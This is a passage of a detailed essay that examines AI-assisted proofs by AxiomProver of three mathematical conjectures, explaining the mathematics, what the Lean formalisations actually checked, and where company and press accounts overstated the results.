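The files now in the repository may not be exactly the ones that came out of the run. Chen and colleagues give the Lean version as 4.26.0 in their paper but as 4.34.0-rc2, a later version, in the current repository notes. Somebody must at least have recompiled the proof, and may have had to adjust it. The earliest version of `solution.lean` is therefore the better source for studying AxiomProver's own output. The current version is just as good for checking that the theorem is true, and the notes include instructions for doing this with Comparator, which tests a Lean proof against a separate file containing the statement.

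### How the Lean proof is organised

The two output files are in a folder named `FelConjecture`. In `solution.lean`, AxiomProver proves the theorem using a series of smaller lemmas that it chose and stated itself. Axiom describes three kinds of lemma, about expanding series, about multiplying them, and about "coefficient operators", which pick out the coefficient of a given power of $t$. These correspond well to the steps of the published proof. AxiomProver took the basic theory of formal power series from Mathlib.

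According to Axiom, the Lean proof also depends on the change of variables $z = e^t$. If so, the main idea came from AxiomProver, and the people who wrote the paper shortened and rearranged its proof.

Some outside evidence supports this. The Lean users in Nguyễn's thread found that the proof needs Mathlib's file on Bernoulli numbers. These numbers appear neither in Fel's formula nor in the published proof, but the factor $t/(e^t - 1)$ in $B(t)$ is their standard exponential generating function. The Lean proof therefore seems to use $B(t)$, or something very close to it, and to take the facts it needs about that factor from Mathlib.

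Chen and colleagues have since published the paper in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*. The journal version lists only the five mathematical contributors as authors.

### Where Ramanujan comes in

Axiom's announcement featured Ramanujan prominently, but the proof doesn't use his work. People had already connected the polynomials $T_n$ to some series in his Lost Notebook. For each $n$, Ramanujan took the series $1 - 3q + 5q^3 - 7q^6 + \cdots$, raised every coefficient to the power $2n+1$, and divided the result by the original series. He conjectured that these quotients, written $U_{2n}(q)$, are quasimodular forms, series with much hidden symmetry. He noticed that they are built from three basic ones, the Eisenstein series $E_2$, $E_4$ and $E_6$. For example, $U_2 = E_2$ and $U_4 = (5E_2^2 - 2E_4)/3$. Bruce Berndt and others confirmed the conjecture in the early 2000s.

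Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono (2025), in *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials*, combined Ramanujan's series with another classical one, $\theta(q) = 1 + 2q + 2q^4 + 2q^9 + \cdots$, to produce a new sequence $Y_0, Y_1, Y_2, \dots$. It includes

$$Y_1 = \frac{\theta^2}{2}, \qquad Y_2 = \frac{3\theta^4 + E_2}{12}.$$

Replacing $\theta^2$ by $\sigma_1$ and $E_2$ by $\sigma_2$ turns these into $\sigma_1/2$ and $(3\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2)/12$, which are $T_1$ and $T_2$. The three mathematicians proved that the same kind of replacement turns $Y_n$ into $T_n$ for every $n$, and used this to prove Fel's other two conjectures. One relates the $T_n$ to polynomials that come up in counting the ways to pay an amount with given coins, and the other expresses the odd-numbered $T_n$ in terms of the even-numbered ones.

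In their July 2025 preprint, released about seven months before Axiom's paper, Amdeberhan and colleagues still list Fel's formula for $K_p$ as a conjecture, so knowing about the connection had not been enough to settle it. Chen and colleagues include the Ramanujan material as historical background and say that "this theory will not be used in our proof", and none of the steps above uses it. The closest link between the two papers is that both use exponential generating functions, which were therefore already familiar to people studying these polynomials.

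Axiom's blog post gives a different first impression. Axiom writes in the opening that the solution "offers an unexpected connection to identities in Ramanujan's century-old Lost Notebook". A reader who stopped there would think that AxiomProver had discovered the connection, or at least that its proof depended on it. Further down, Axiom correctly credits the connection to Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono, and warns that the post is "not a sweeping claim about automating research". But the misleading parts, the subtitle and the introduction, are the most likely to be repeated.

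Axiom's post is also inaccurate on two smaller points. Axiom writes that AxiomProver "gives" a closed formula for $K_p(S)$, but the formula was Fel's and was in the input file. Axiom also calls the formula "generator-independent", but every $\sigma_k$ and $\delta_k$ in it depends on the generators (the coin values).

Harvey's eWeek article, *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* (2026), goes further. It describes the inputs accurately but presents the result as AI discovering "something genuinely new". The proof was new, but the formula was five years old. The headline also implies that people had tried to prove the formula and failed, and there is little sign of that. Two days before the article appeared, Thomas Browning reported in Nguyễn's thread that he had found six citations of the paper containing the conjecture, five in papers Fel had written alone and one in Axiom's.

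## The Chen–Gendron conjecture, where the system found the missing step

AxiomProver worked on k-differentials in two phases. In the discovery phase, it received the counting conjecture and returned an argument that proves it. In the formalisation phase, it received one lemma from that argument and returned a Lean proof of it. The idea for the whole proof came from AxiomProver, but Lean checked a smaller share of this proof than of the proof of Fel's conjecture.

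### Flat surfaces with corners

Gluing two equilateral triangles of the same size together along all three edges makes a sphere, in the loose sense of a closed surface without holes. It looks like a flat cushion with three corners. The creases along the edges don't matter, because they don't change any distance measured along the surface. The corners, called cone points, do matter, because a full turn around each one is only 60° + 60° = 120°, compared with 360° around an ordinary point.

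Carry an arrow around a corner, keeping it parallel to itself all the way, and it comes back turned by 120°. On the surface of a k-differential, arrows can come back turned only by multiples of 360°/$k$, so the cushion is an example with $k = 3$. In formulas, a k-differential is an expression $f(z)\,(dz)^k$, where $z$ is a complex coordinate on the surface. A zero of $f$ of order $r$ gives a cone angle of $(k+r)/k$ times 360°. Poles count as zeros of negative order, and the cushion's corners have $r = -2$. (At a pole of order $k$ or more, the surface runs off to infinity instead.)

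Spin parity takes two steps to define. In *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*, Chen and Gendron (2021) first remove the turning by joining copies of the surface into a larger surface, the canonical cover, on which every arrow returns pointing in its original direction. Three copies of the cushion make six triangles, which fit together into a regular hexagon. Gluing the hexagon's opposite sides gives a doughnut with no cone points.

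On the canonical cover, the k-differential has a $k$th root, which is an ordinary differential $\omega$. If all zeros and poles of $\omega$ have even order, the spin parity is odd or even according to how many independent functions on the cover meet two conditions. The function may have poles only where $\omega$ has zeros, with order up to $a$ at a zero of order $2a$. Where $\omega$ has a pole of order $2a$, the function must have a zero of order at least $a$. For the hexagonal doughnut, $\omega$ has no zeros or poles, so the function can't have poles and only constants qualify. These are all multiples of 1, so there is one independent function and the cushion has odd parity.

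Deforming a surface while keeping the orders of its zeros and poles can change the number of functions, but not the parity of that number. Surfaces with different parities therefore belong to separate families. Chen and Gendron were trying to sort k-differentials into such families. They found that parity separates families for odd $k$, with one exception, but not for even $k$ (leaving aside k-differentials that are powers of simpler ones).

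### From surfaces to a count

The parity is useful, but for odd $k$ it was hard to compute even on spheres and doughnuts, because the canonical cover can have many holes when the original surface has none.

Chen and Gendron began with spheres that have three special points, of orders $2m_1$, $2m_2$ and $2m_3$, where $m_1 + m_2 + m_3 = -k$. They showed that when none of the $m_i$ shares a factor with $k$, one can choose the independent functions so that each is described by three whole numbers $c_1, c_2, c_3 \ge 0$ that add up to $(k-3)/2$ and satisfy a condition on remainders. Counting the functions then means counting these triples, or just the pairs $(c_1, c_2)$, since $c_3$ follows from the other two. Let $m = (k-1)/2$, $b_1 = m - c_1$ and $b_2 = m - c_2$. The count is then $N_k(n)$ from the problem that AxiomProver received, which is the number of pairs $(b_1, b_2)$ where both numbers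 lie between 1 and $m$, they add up to at least $m + 1$, and $b_2$ and $nb_1$ leave the same remainder on division by $k$. Here $n$ depends only on the three orders. For the cushion, $k = 3$, $m = 1$ and $n = 1$, and the only pair is $(1, 1)$, so the count is 1, which agrees with the single function on the hexagonal doughnut.

Spheres with more special points come from simpler ones, by splitting a special point in two. The parities of the pieces add up. A similar step takes doughnuts back to spheres. Everything therefore depended on the parity of $N_k(n)$, and Chen and Gendron conjectured that, whenever neither $n$ nor $n+1$ shares a factor with $k$,

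$$N_k(n) \equiv \left\lfloor \frac{k+1}{4} \right\rfloor \pmod 2.$$

This gives a simple answer for prime $k$. If $k$ leaves remainder 1 or 7 when divided by 8, every sphere has even parity. If the remainder is 3 or 5, a sphere has the same parity as the number of $m_i$ that $k$ does not divide. For a doughnut, one adds $d + 1$, where $d$ is the rotation number, a whole number that labels the family.

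In their abstract, Chen and Gendron called this "an amusing conjecture in number theory". They tested it for every odd $k$ up to 21. The counts vary, as a selection of the cases shows.

| $k$ | Values of $N_k(n)$ over all permitted $n$ | $\lfloor (k+1)/4 \rfloor$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| 19 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 21 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 |

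They could also prove the case $n = 1$ for every $k$, because $N_k(1)$ is the number of whole numbers from $(k+1)/4$ to $(k-1)/2$. They had no argument for general $n$.

### How the proof works

The proof depends on a sum that does not appear in the conjecture:

$$F_k(a) = \left\lfloor \frac{a + m}{k} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{2a + m}{k} \right\rfloor + \cdots + \left\lfloor \frac{ma + m}{k} \right\rfloor.$$

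Adding $m$ before dividing has the effect of rounding, so the $i$th term is $ai/k$ rounded to the nearest whole number. (There are no ties, because $k$ is odd.) Lemma 2.5 in the paper by Chen and colleagues is the identity

$$N_k(n) = F_k(n+1) - F_k(n).$$

To see why it holds, fix $i$ and go from $n$ to $n+1$. The fraction $ni/k$ grows by $i/k$, which is less than a half, so its rounded value either stays the same or goes up by 1. Let $r$ be the remainder of $ni$ on division by $k$. The rounded value goes up exactly when $ni/k$ rounds down, which means $r \le m$, and $(n+1)i/k$ rounds up, which means $r + i \ge m + 1$. These are the conditions for $(i, r)$ to be one of the pairs in $N_k(n)$, so each pair adds 1 to the difference and nothing else contributes.

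If $k = 5$ and $n = 1$, then $m = 2$. The fractions in $F_5(1)$ are $1/5$ and $2/5$, which both round to 0. In $F_5(2)$ they are $2/5$ and $4/5$, which round to 0 and 1. So $F_5(2) - F_5(1) = 1 - 0 = 1$. The increase happens at $i = 2$, where $r = 2$, and $(2, 2)$ is the only pair that $N_5(1)$ counts.

It remains to find the parity of $F_k(a)$, and this is the job of Lemma 2.4. It uses Jacobi symbols. For a prime $k$ that does not divide $a$, the symbol $\left(\frac{a}{k}\right)$ is $+1$ if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as $a$ on division by $k$, and $-1$ if none does. Squares leave remainders 0, 1 and 4 on division by 5, for instance, so $\left(\frac{4}{5}\right) = 1$ and $\left(\frac{2}{5}\right) = -1$. For an odd number $k$ that is not prime, one multiplies the symbols for its prime factors. Two nineteenth-century lemmas give the symbol by counting:

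- Gauss and Schering: take the remainders of $a, 2a, \dots, ma$ on division by $k$, and let $G(a)$ be the number of them that exceed $m$. The symbol is $+1$ if $G(a)$ is even and $-1$ if it is odd.
- Eisenstein: if $a$ is odd, the same rule works with $E(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lfloor ai/k \rfloor$ in place of $G(a)$.

Rounding to the nearest whole number means rounding down, then adding 1 if the remainder exceeds $m$. So $F_k(a) = E(a) + G(a)$, and the lemmas combine as follows.

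If $a$ is odd, $E(a)$ and $G(a)$ give the same symbol, so they have the same parity and $F_k(a)$ is even. If $a$ is even, Eisenstein's lemma does not apply to $a$, but it applies to $a + k$, which is odd and has the same symbol. Replacing $a$ by $a + k$ increases $E(a)$ by $1 + 2 + \cdots + m$, so $F_k(a)$ has the same parity as that sum when $a$ is even.

Exactly one of $n$ and $n+1$ is odd, so $F_k(n+1) - F_k(n)$ has the same parity as $1 + 2 + \cdots + m$ for every $n$. This sum is even when $k$ leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8 and odd when it leaves 3 or 5, and the same is true of $\lfloor (k+1)/4 \rfloor$. Together with Lemma 2.5, this proves the conjecture.

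### The discovery phase

AxiomProver produced the reformulation in terms of Jacobi symbols and the reduction to the sum $F_k$ in a phase when it had only the conjecture to work from. This took one night, according to wal.sh's *AxiomProver*, a page of notes on a software developer's website.

The same notes describe Jacobi symbols as something "that humans had missed" in this problem. That is fair, but Chen and Gendron had been close. To state their theorems, they sorted the prime factors of $k$ into those that leave remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8 and those that leave 3 or 5. A textbook rule uses the same two groups to determine whether 2 is a square modulo a prime. The right-hand side of the conjecture is therefore the symbol $\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)$ written another way, and a number theorist could have suspected this from the 2021 paper. The missing step was a way to put the left-hand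 side, a count of pairs, into the same form, and $F_k$ provides it.

The problem had also received more human attention than most of Axiom's. Chen and Gendron posted it in January 2021, five years before the proof, and they needed the answer. In their acknowledgements, Chen thanks the mathematician Dubi Kelmer for conversations about the conjecture. So at least some people wanted a proof and didn't have one, but a few conversations are not a sustained effort, and this doesn't show that the problem was hard.

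Chen and colleagues describe the system's role with restraint. They credit it with identifying the classical lemmas, and they call the case a proof of principle in which AI "can assist with the retrieval, reformulation, and formal verification" of parts of a proof. "Retrieval" describes some of the work well, since Eisenstein's lemma and the Gauss–Schering lemma were already in the literature and AxiomProver had to identify them as relevant. The rounding sum is more inventive, although sums of this type are common in proofs about Jacobi symbols, including Eisenstein's.

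Outsiders can't examine this phase directly, because the only inputs in the public repository are the task file and the Lean version for the formalisation run. The published paper includes the argument, but not AxiomProver's original version or how much people tidied it up.

### The formalisation phase

For the second phase, people put only Lemma 2.5 in the task file. AxiomProver translated it into Lean and proved it without further help. The formal statement defines $N_k(n)$ and $F_k(a)$ and gives the identity between them, without mentioning parity, Jacobi symbols or surfaces.

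The formal proof is 149 lines long, less than half the length of AxiomProver's shortest Putnam proof, according to wal.sh's *Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*, a record of attempts to compile the files in the week they came out. Its helper lemmas closely follow the reasoning above. One of them, `floor_term_eq_indicator`, turns the change in each rounded term into a 0 or a 1. Others rewrite the count of pairs and the difference $F_k(n+1) - F_k(n)$ as sums over $i$. A single line then proves the main theorem by substituting these results into one another. The developer couldn't get the right version of Lean to run on the FreeBSD operating system, but got it running on a rented Linux machine. Lean took about 15 to 20 minutes to build Mathlib and about five seconds to compile AxiomProver's files.

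The Lean file alone gives a misleading idea of the result. In Nguyễn's thread, Adam Topaz meant to examine the proof of Fel's conjecture but opened the k-differentials repository by mistake. He judged its contents "very very very far from" the theory-building mathematics that Axiom had advertised. He was right about the file, which is an exercise in rounding and remainders, but the idea that makes the exercise worth doing belongs to the other phase and does not appear in the file.

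AxiomProver marked the lemma's unnecessary conditions on common factors by putting an underscore before their names in `solution.lean`. Chen and colleagues credit the system with correctly identifying that the proof never uses them. The credit should be modest, because Lean itself warns about unused conditions and the underscore is the usual way to silence the warning. The conditions are unnecessary because, by the argument above, a common factor of $n$ and $k$ can at worst make $r = 0$. Then $r + i$ is at most $m$, so the pair doesn't count and the rounded value doesn't change.

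The conjecture itself still fails without the conditions. Take $k = 3$ and $n = 2$, so that $n + 1$ shares the factor 3 with $k$. The only candidate pair is $(1, 1)$, and it fails because 1 and 2 leave different remainders on division by 3. So $N_3(2) = 0$ is even, but $\lfloor 4/4 \rfloor = 1$ is odd. The identity still holds, since $F_3(3) - F_3(2) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Lemma 2.4 requires the conditions because a Jacobi symbol is $+1$ or $-1$ only when its two numbers share no factor.

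### The part that Lean did not check

Lean has not checked Lemma 2.4, the step from the two lemmas to the conjecture, or any of the geometry. For these parts, readers depend on mathematicians, including the referee thanked in the July 2026 version. The geometry appeared in *Documenta Mathematica* in 2022, so the only new mathematics that Lean has not checked is Lemma 2.4 and the few lines that connect it to the conjecture.

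Chen and colleagues left out Lemma 2.4 to avoid the extra work of formalising the two classical lemmas. Mathlib's file on the subject, the Lean community's *Lemmas of Gauss and Eisenstein*, states both results for prime numbers only. The conjecture concerns every odd $k$ from 3 upwards, including composite numbers such as 9, 15 and 21, so formalising Lemma 2.4 would have required extending both classical lemmas.

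There is a way round this, however, because the Jacobi symbols cancel. The argument above never needs to know whether $\left(\frac{a}{k}\right)$ is $+1$ or $-1$, only that two ways of computing it agree. One can leave the symbols out altogether:

- For each $i$ from 1 to $m$, let $q_i$ be $ai/k$ rounded to the nearest whole number, and write $ai = kq_i + s_i$. Then $s_i$ lies between $-m$ and $m$.
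- If $a$ shares no factor with $k$, the sizes $|s_i|$ are the numbers $1, 2, \dots, m$ in some order.
- Adding up the $m$ equations gives $a(1 + \cdots + m) = kF_k(a) + (s_1 + \cdots + s_m)$.
- Changing the sign of a number does not change its parity, and $k$ is odd. So $F_k(a)$ has the same parity as $(a+1)(1 + \cdots + m)$.

This gives the same parities as before, for odd and for even $a$. The second step is the main ingredient in the usual proof of Gauss's lemma, and the Lean community's file already contains it for primes. The version for odd $k$ needs only basic facts about remainders. So a complete Lean proof of the conjecture was probably feasible in February without adding much, if anything, to the library. That is much easier to see now that $F_k$ is known, and it doesn't diminish the discovery. But it suggests that the missing half was left out mainly because of a choice about what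 to test, not because the mathematics was difficult.

For k-differentials, the checker verified only one lemma, though some accounts give the impression that the whole proof was formally verified. Axios reported in May 2026 that AxiomProver produces "full, machine-checkable proofs" and that a separate checker verifies every step. That describes the work on Fel's conjecture well. The notes on wal.sh go further and say that the system generated complete formal proofs for all four problems. But the same website's record of compiling the files prints the full formal statement for k-differentials, which is just the identity between $N_k(n)$ and $F_k(n+1) - F_k(n)$.

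The formalisation has covered only the combinatorial identity from the start. The statement that wal.sh compiled on 6 February 2026, within days of the paper's first version, is the same identity that the July revision describes. Chen and colleagues state this limit openly in the July revision. They write in the abstract that AxiomProver obtained the proof and that it formalised "the proof of the combinatorial identity". In the appendix, under the heading "Scope of Formalization", they name Lemma 2.4 as the part they did not formalise and explain why. They also report using AXLE to confirm that `solution.lean` proves the statement in `problem.lean`, which checks only Lemma 2.5.

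The Lean proofs in Axiom's September 2026 papers assume published theorems. The same approach would have suited the k-differentials proof, which could have assumed Eisenstein's lemma and the Gauss–Schering lemma. Lean would then have checked the whole counting conjecture except for these two textbook facts, and the Jacobi symbols would have appeared in the Lean file.

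## Partly regular primes, where people built a paper round a machine-proved theorem

The central theorem of the paper on regular primes is about Bernoulli numbers. AxiomProver proved it from its written statement, and Lean checked the whole proof. Mathematicians then combined the theorem with results from the literature to draw conclusions about more advanced subjects (class groups, p-adic L-functions, modular forms and K-groups), but Lean has not checked any of these conclusions.

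### Irregular primes

The Bernoulli numbers $B_0, B_1, B_2, \dots$ come from the series that also appears in the proof of Fel's conjecture:

$$\frac{t}{e^t - 1} = \sum_{n \ge 0} B_n \frac{t^n}{n!}.$$

From $B_3$ onwards, every odd-numbered one is 0. The first eight even-numbered ones after $B_0$ are

$$\frac{1}{6}, \quad -\frac{1}{30}, \quad \frac{1}{42}, \quad -\frac{1}{30}, \quad \frac{5}{66}, \quad -\frac{691}{2730}, \quad \frac{7}{6}, \quad -\frac{3617}{510}.$$

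A prime $p$ is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers $B_2, B_4, \ldots, B_{p-3}$. The prime 691 is irregular because it divides the numerator of $B_{12}$. The smallest irregular prime is 37, and the first numerator it divides is that of $B_{32}$. According to PrimePages' *regular prime*, the next few are 59, 67, 101 and 103, and 157 is the first prime to divide two of the numerators in its range.

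Very little is proved about how common regular and irregular primes are. If Siegel's conjecture is right, most primes are regular, but nobody has shown that there are infinitely many regular ones. Jensen proved that there are infinitely many irregular primes. Luca, Pizarro-Madariaga and Pomerance, in *On the counting function of irregular primes*, proved that there are at least about $\log\log x / \log\log\log x$ of them up to $x$, which is only roughly 3 for $x = 10^{100}$.

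### What AxiomProver proved

The question gets easier if $p$ only has to avoid the numerators near the start of the sequence. Chen and colleagues call a prime $m$-regular if it divides no numerator of $B_{2k}$ with $2k \le m$ (and $2k \le p-3$, as before). They let the range grow with the prime, up to

$$M_\alpha(p) = \left\lfloor \frac{\sqrt{p}}{(\log p)^\alpha} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\alpha$ is a fixed number above $1/2$. A prime that is $M_\alpha(p)$-regular is partially regular. Theorem 1.1 of the paper states that, for some constant $C_\alpha$ and all large $X$,

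$$\#\{p \le X : p \text{ is not partially regular}\} \le C_\alpha \frac{X}{(\log X)^{2\alpha}}.$$

There are about $X/\log X$ primes up to $X$, so the exceptions become a vanishing share of them.

When $\alpha = 0.6$, the range for $p = 691$ ends at 8. The numerators of $B_2$, $B_4$, $B_6$ and $B_8$ are all 1 or $-1$, so 691 is partially regular even though it is irregular. The smallest prime that is not partially regular for this $\alpha$ is 3617. Its range ends at 17, which includes $B_{16}$, and 3617 divides the numerator of $B_{16}$.

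The theorem's bound on the share of exceptions shrinks slowly. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it is a constant divided by $(\log X)^{0.2}$, so halving it requires multiplying the number of digits in $X$ by 32. The true share is probably far smaller. If $p$ divides each numerator with probability about $1/p$, the assumption behind Siegel's conjecture, then a prime near one million has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing at least one of the approximately 103 relevant numerators.

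### The published proof

The proof uses the fact that a fixed set of numerators has only finitely many prime factors. The eight numerators above have four between them (5, 7, 691 and 3617), so no other prime can fail to be 16-regular. The primes 5 and 7 are also 16-regular, because their ranges stop at $p-3$. The main task is to estimate how many prime factors the numerators can have when the set is large.

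Fix $X$ and let $m = M_\alpha(X)$. The range grows with $p$, apart from some small primes that make no difference in the end, so a prime up to $X$ that fails in its own range also fails to be $m$-regular. It must therefore divide the product

$$P_m = \prod_{k=1}^{m} |\text{numerator of } B_{2k}|.$$

This product runs up to $B_{2m}$, twice as far as necessary, but the extra factors only affect the constant.

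Next, Chen and colleagues bound the size of $P_m$. Euler's formula gives

$$|B_{2k}| = \frac{2\,(2k)!}{(2\pi)^{2k}} \left(1 + \frac{1}{2^{2k}} + \frac{1}{3^{2k}} + \cdots \right),$$

where the sum in brackets is less than 2. To get from $B_{2k}$ to its numerator, one multiplies by the denominator. By the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, that denominator is the product of all primes $\ell$ for which $\ell - 1$ divides $2k$. For $B_{12}$ these primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, and their product is 2730. They are all at most $2k+1$, so the denominator is at most $(2k+1)!$. The numerator is then smaller than $4\,(2k)!\,(2k+1)!$, and its logarithm is at most a constant times $k \log(2k)$. Adding up over $k$ gives

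$$\log P_m \le C_2\, m^2 \log m.$$

The size of $P_m$ limits how many different primes can divide it. If $n$ has $t$ different prime factors, then $n$ is at least the product of the first $t$ primes, whose logarithm is about $t \log t$. Hence $t$ is at most a constant times $\log n / \log\log n$. For $n = P_m$, the numerator is at most $C_2\, m^2 \log m$ and the denominator is at least $\log m$. The logarithms cancel, so at most a constant times $m^2$ primes divide $P_m$. Since $m^2 \le X/(\log X)^{2\alpha}$, this proves the theorem.

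This bound is negligible next to the number of primes up to $X$ only if $\alpha > 1/2$. If we used only the fact that every prime factor is at least 2, we would get at most $\log n/\log 2$ prime factors of $n$. The logarithm would then not cancel, and with the extra $\log m$ in the bound, the proof would need $\alpha > 1$.

Earlier work also counts the primes that divide Bernoulli numerators. Luca and colleagues count the prime factors of a very similar product, but they need a lower bound, because every prime factor of their product is irregular. The upper bound needed here is much easier to get, since it requires only the size of the product.

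### AxiomProver's own proof

Chen and colleagues wrote the proof above, and they say that AxiomProver's version does not resemble it at first glance. The system could take Euler's formula from Mathlib, but it had to prove the bound on the denominators, and that proof takes up more than a quarter of `solution.lean`.

In the course of proving it, AxiomProver derived the von Staudt–Clausen theorem. Chen and colleagues describe the derivation as independent. The theorem dates from 1840 and is in textbooks, so a language model has very likely met it in training, and "independent" here means that nobody supplied the theorem or a Lean proof of it. It is still a useful ability. A prover that can fill a gap in the library halfway through another argument can attempt many more problems. (Mathlib now includes the theorem, with a proof based on one that Rado published in 1934, so a new run could simply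 cite it.)

The published proof doesn't need anything as precise as von Staudt–Clausen. It uses only the bound $(2k+1)!$, and that follows from a classical formula,

$$B_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{1}{i+1} \sum_{j=0}^{i} (-1)^j \binom{i}{j} j^n \qquad (n \ge 1).$$

The inner sums are whole numbers, so the denominator of $B_n$ divides the least common multiple of $1, 2, \dots, n+1$. Much of the Lean file may therefore be unnecessary, at least for a theorem with an unspecified constant.

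It is less clear how AxiomProver bounded the number of prime factors. Axiom Math's post lists the Prime Number Theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to $X$, among the tools the system had to use. The published proof uses the theorem to estimate the product of the first $t$ primes. But Chen and colleagues report that in later experiments they gave AxiomProver a Lean formalisation of the theorem, maintained by Alex Kontorovich, and the system did not need it.

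These statements concern different runs, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the main run had no such outside project to draw on. If AxiomProver had proved the Prime Number Theorem itself, that would have been a much bigger feat than deriving von Staudt–Clausen, and the paper would surely have mentioned it. The theorem is also easy to avoid. Any $t$ different primes are $t$ different whole numbers above 1, so their product is at least $(t+1)!$, whose logarithm is about $t \log t$. With this bound, the inequality in Theorem 1.1 needs no information about how primes are distributed. Only the phrase "almost every prime" does, and Pafnuty Chebyshev's weaker estimate from around 1850 is enough for that.

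Most likely, then, the post describes the tools used in the published proof rather than those in the Lean file. The paper and the repository notes don't describe how the main run handled this step, but `solution.lean` is public, so a Lean user could check by listing the theorems it depends on.

### The later runs and the constant 10

The constant 10, which works for every $\alpha > 1/2$, came from one of the later experiments, not the main run. Chen and colleagues added it to the paper as a remark and put the Lean files in a separate folder, `extension`. They don't say whether anyone had asked AxiomProver for an explicit constant. In that experiment, AxiomProver also proved the bound on the denominators directly, without using the von Staudt–Clausen theorem.

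It is not very surprising that a single constant works for every $\alpha$, because in the published proof $\alpha$ affects how large $X$ has to be but not the constants in the main estimates. The constant 10 is also far from the best possible, since the same argument gives any constant above $1/8$ for large $X$ if one multiplies only the numerators that are in the range and estimates their sizes more carefully. The difference matters in practice because, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and the constant 10, the theorem's bound is larger than the total number of primes until $X$ has more than 43,000 digits.

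The extra run made the theorem more explicit without extending its range, and it had help that the main run did not. Claims about a proof "from its statement" apply to the version with an unspecified constant.

Readers who want files closer to the original run can use a release from 25 March 2026. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists it as built on Lean 4.26.0 (*PartialRegularity*, 2026). Chen and colleagues have since moved the repository to a later version of Lean.

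### What people added

Kummer studied regular primes while working on Fermat's Last Theorem. For an exponent $p$, he added to the whole numbers a complex number $\zeta_p$ whose $p$th power is 1, so that $x^p + y^p$ splits into $p$ simple factors. But factorisation into primes may not be unique in the enlarged number system. The class group measures how far unique factorisation fails, and $p$ is regular exactly when $p$ does not divide the size of this group.

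The part of the class group that involves $p$ splits into $p-1$ pieces, $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_{p-2}$. Vandiver's conjecture states that all the even-numbered pieces are trivial, which means that they contain only one element. Two older theorems connect the even pieces to Bernoulli numbers:

- Jacques Herbrand (1932): if $p$ does not divide the numerator of $B_{2k}$, then $A_{p-2k}$ is trivial.
- Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt (1958): if $A_{p-2k}$ is trivial, then so is $A_{2k}$.

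Together with Theorem 1.1, they show that for almost every prime the pieces $A_2, A_4, \dots$ are trivial up to $M_\alpha(p)$. This is the paper's partial version of Vandiver's conjecture. Chen and colleagues cite the Herbrand–Ribet theorem, which includes the converse of Herbrand's result that Ken Ribet proved in 1976. The converse isn't needed for this deduction. (Ribet himself commented on an earlier version of the paper.)

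The paper's other conclusions follow the same plan.

| Conclusion, for almost every $p$ and every $2k$ in the range | What people combined with Theorem 1.1 |
|---|---|
| $A_{2k}$ is trivial | The theorems of Herbrand and Leopoldt |
| The p-adic L-function attached to $2k$ has no zeros among the p-adic integers | The main conjecture of Iwasawa theory, which Barry Mazur and Andrew Wiles proved |
| No cusp form of weight $2k$ matches an Eisenstein series modulo $p$ | Known links between Bernoulli numbers and modular forms |
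| The group $K_{4k-2}(\mathbb{Z})$ has no elements of order $p$ | Known links between Bernoulli numbers and K-groups |

Ramanujan's function $\tau(n)$ satisfies a congruence of the kind that the conclusion about cusp forms rules out within its range. The values $\tau(n)$ are the coefficients of a cusp form of weight 12, and $\tau(n)$ always leaves the same remainder on division by 691 as the sum of the 11th powers of the divisors of $n$. For $n = 2$, $\tau(2) = -24$ and $1 + 2^{11} = 2049$, which differ by $3 \times 691$. This happens because 691 divides the numerator of $B_{12}$. It doesn't conflict with the partial regularity of 691, since the range for that prime stops at 8 and there are no such cusp forms below weight 12.

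Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they did not ask AxiomProver to prove the theorems they cite. The paper's abstract makes the division between those theorems and AxiomProver's proof slightly less clear, because it defines partial regularity by the pieces of the class group and then gives the condition on Bernoulli numerators as equivalent. That equivalence is the Herbrand–Ribet theorem, and the statement given to AxiomProver used the condition on numerators. Other people have formalised part of this connection in Reservoir's *Kummer's Criterion*, which gives a Lean proof that the two definitions of a regular prime agree. But that result is about the class group as a whole, and the paper's conclusions depend on its separate pieces.

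The deductions are short, and two of them could be tidier. The paper uses the main conjecture, a very deep theorem, to show that the p-adic L-functions have no zeros. It could instead use the textbook fact that the values of such a function at any two p-adic integers leave the same remainder on division by $p$. One of those values is $-(1 - p^{2k-1})B_{2k}/2k$, which $p$ does not divide if $p$ is partially regular and $2k$ is in the range.

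The paper also lists as a consequence of Theorem 1.1 that $1^{2k} + 2^{2k} + \cdots + (p-1)^{2k}$ and $pB_{2k}$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p^2$. This is true for every prime $p$ with $2k \le p-3$, regular or not. Partial regularity adds only that the remainder is not 0. Neither point makes a conclusion false, but both are in the part of the paper that people wrote and Lean did not check.

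Guo and Tao (2026), number theorists outside Axiom, cite the result in *Density of Vanishing of Certain Eigenspaces of Cyclotomic Class Groups*, listing it as proved among other partial results on Vandiver's conjecture. Earlier authors had checked the conjecture for every prime below $2^{31}$, about two billion. Others had shown that $A_2, A_4, \dots, A_{32}$ are trivial for every prime, and Guo and Tao add $A_{34}$. The numerator of $B_{34}$ is $17 \times 151628697551$ and 17 is regular, so they had to test only the larger factor, which took about three hours on a laptop. Theorem 1.1 covers far more pieces when $p$ is large, but allows some unidentified exceptions.

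Guo and Tao also prove a density theorem of their own, for pieces far outside the range of AxiomProver's theorem. For almost every prime $p$ that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8, the pieces numbered $(p+3)/4$ and $(3p+1)/4$ are trivial. Their proof uses the statistical distribution of values of L-functions. Counting prime factors wouldn't work here, because the product of so many numerators could have more prime factors than there are primes up to $X$.

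## Dead ends, where the system found the formula and people missed an earlier proof

The dead-ends problem was the only one of the four that AxiomProver received without the answer, so it had to find a formula and then prove it.

### Digit walks

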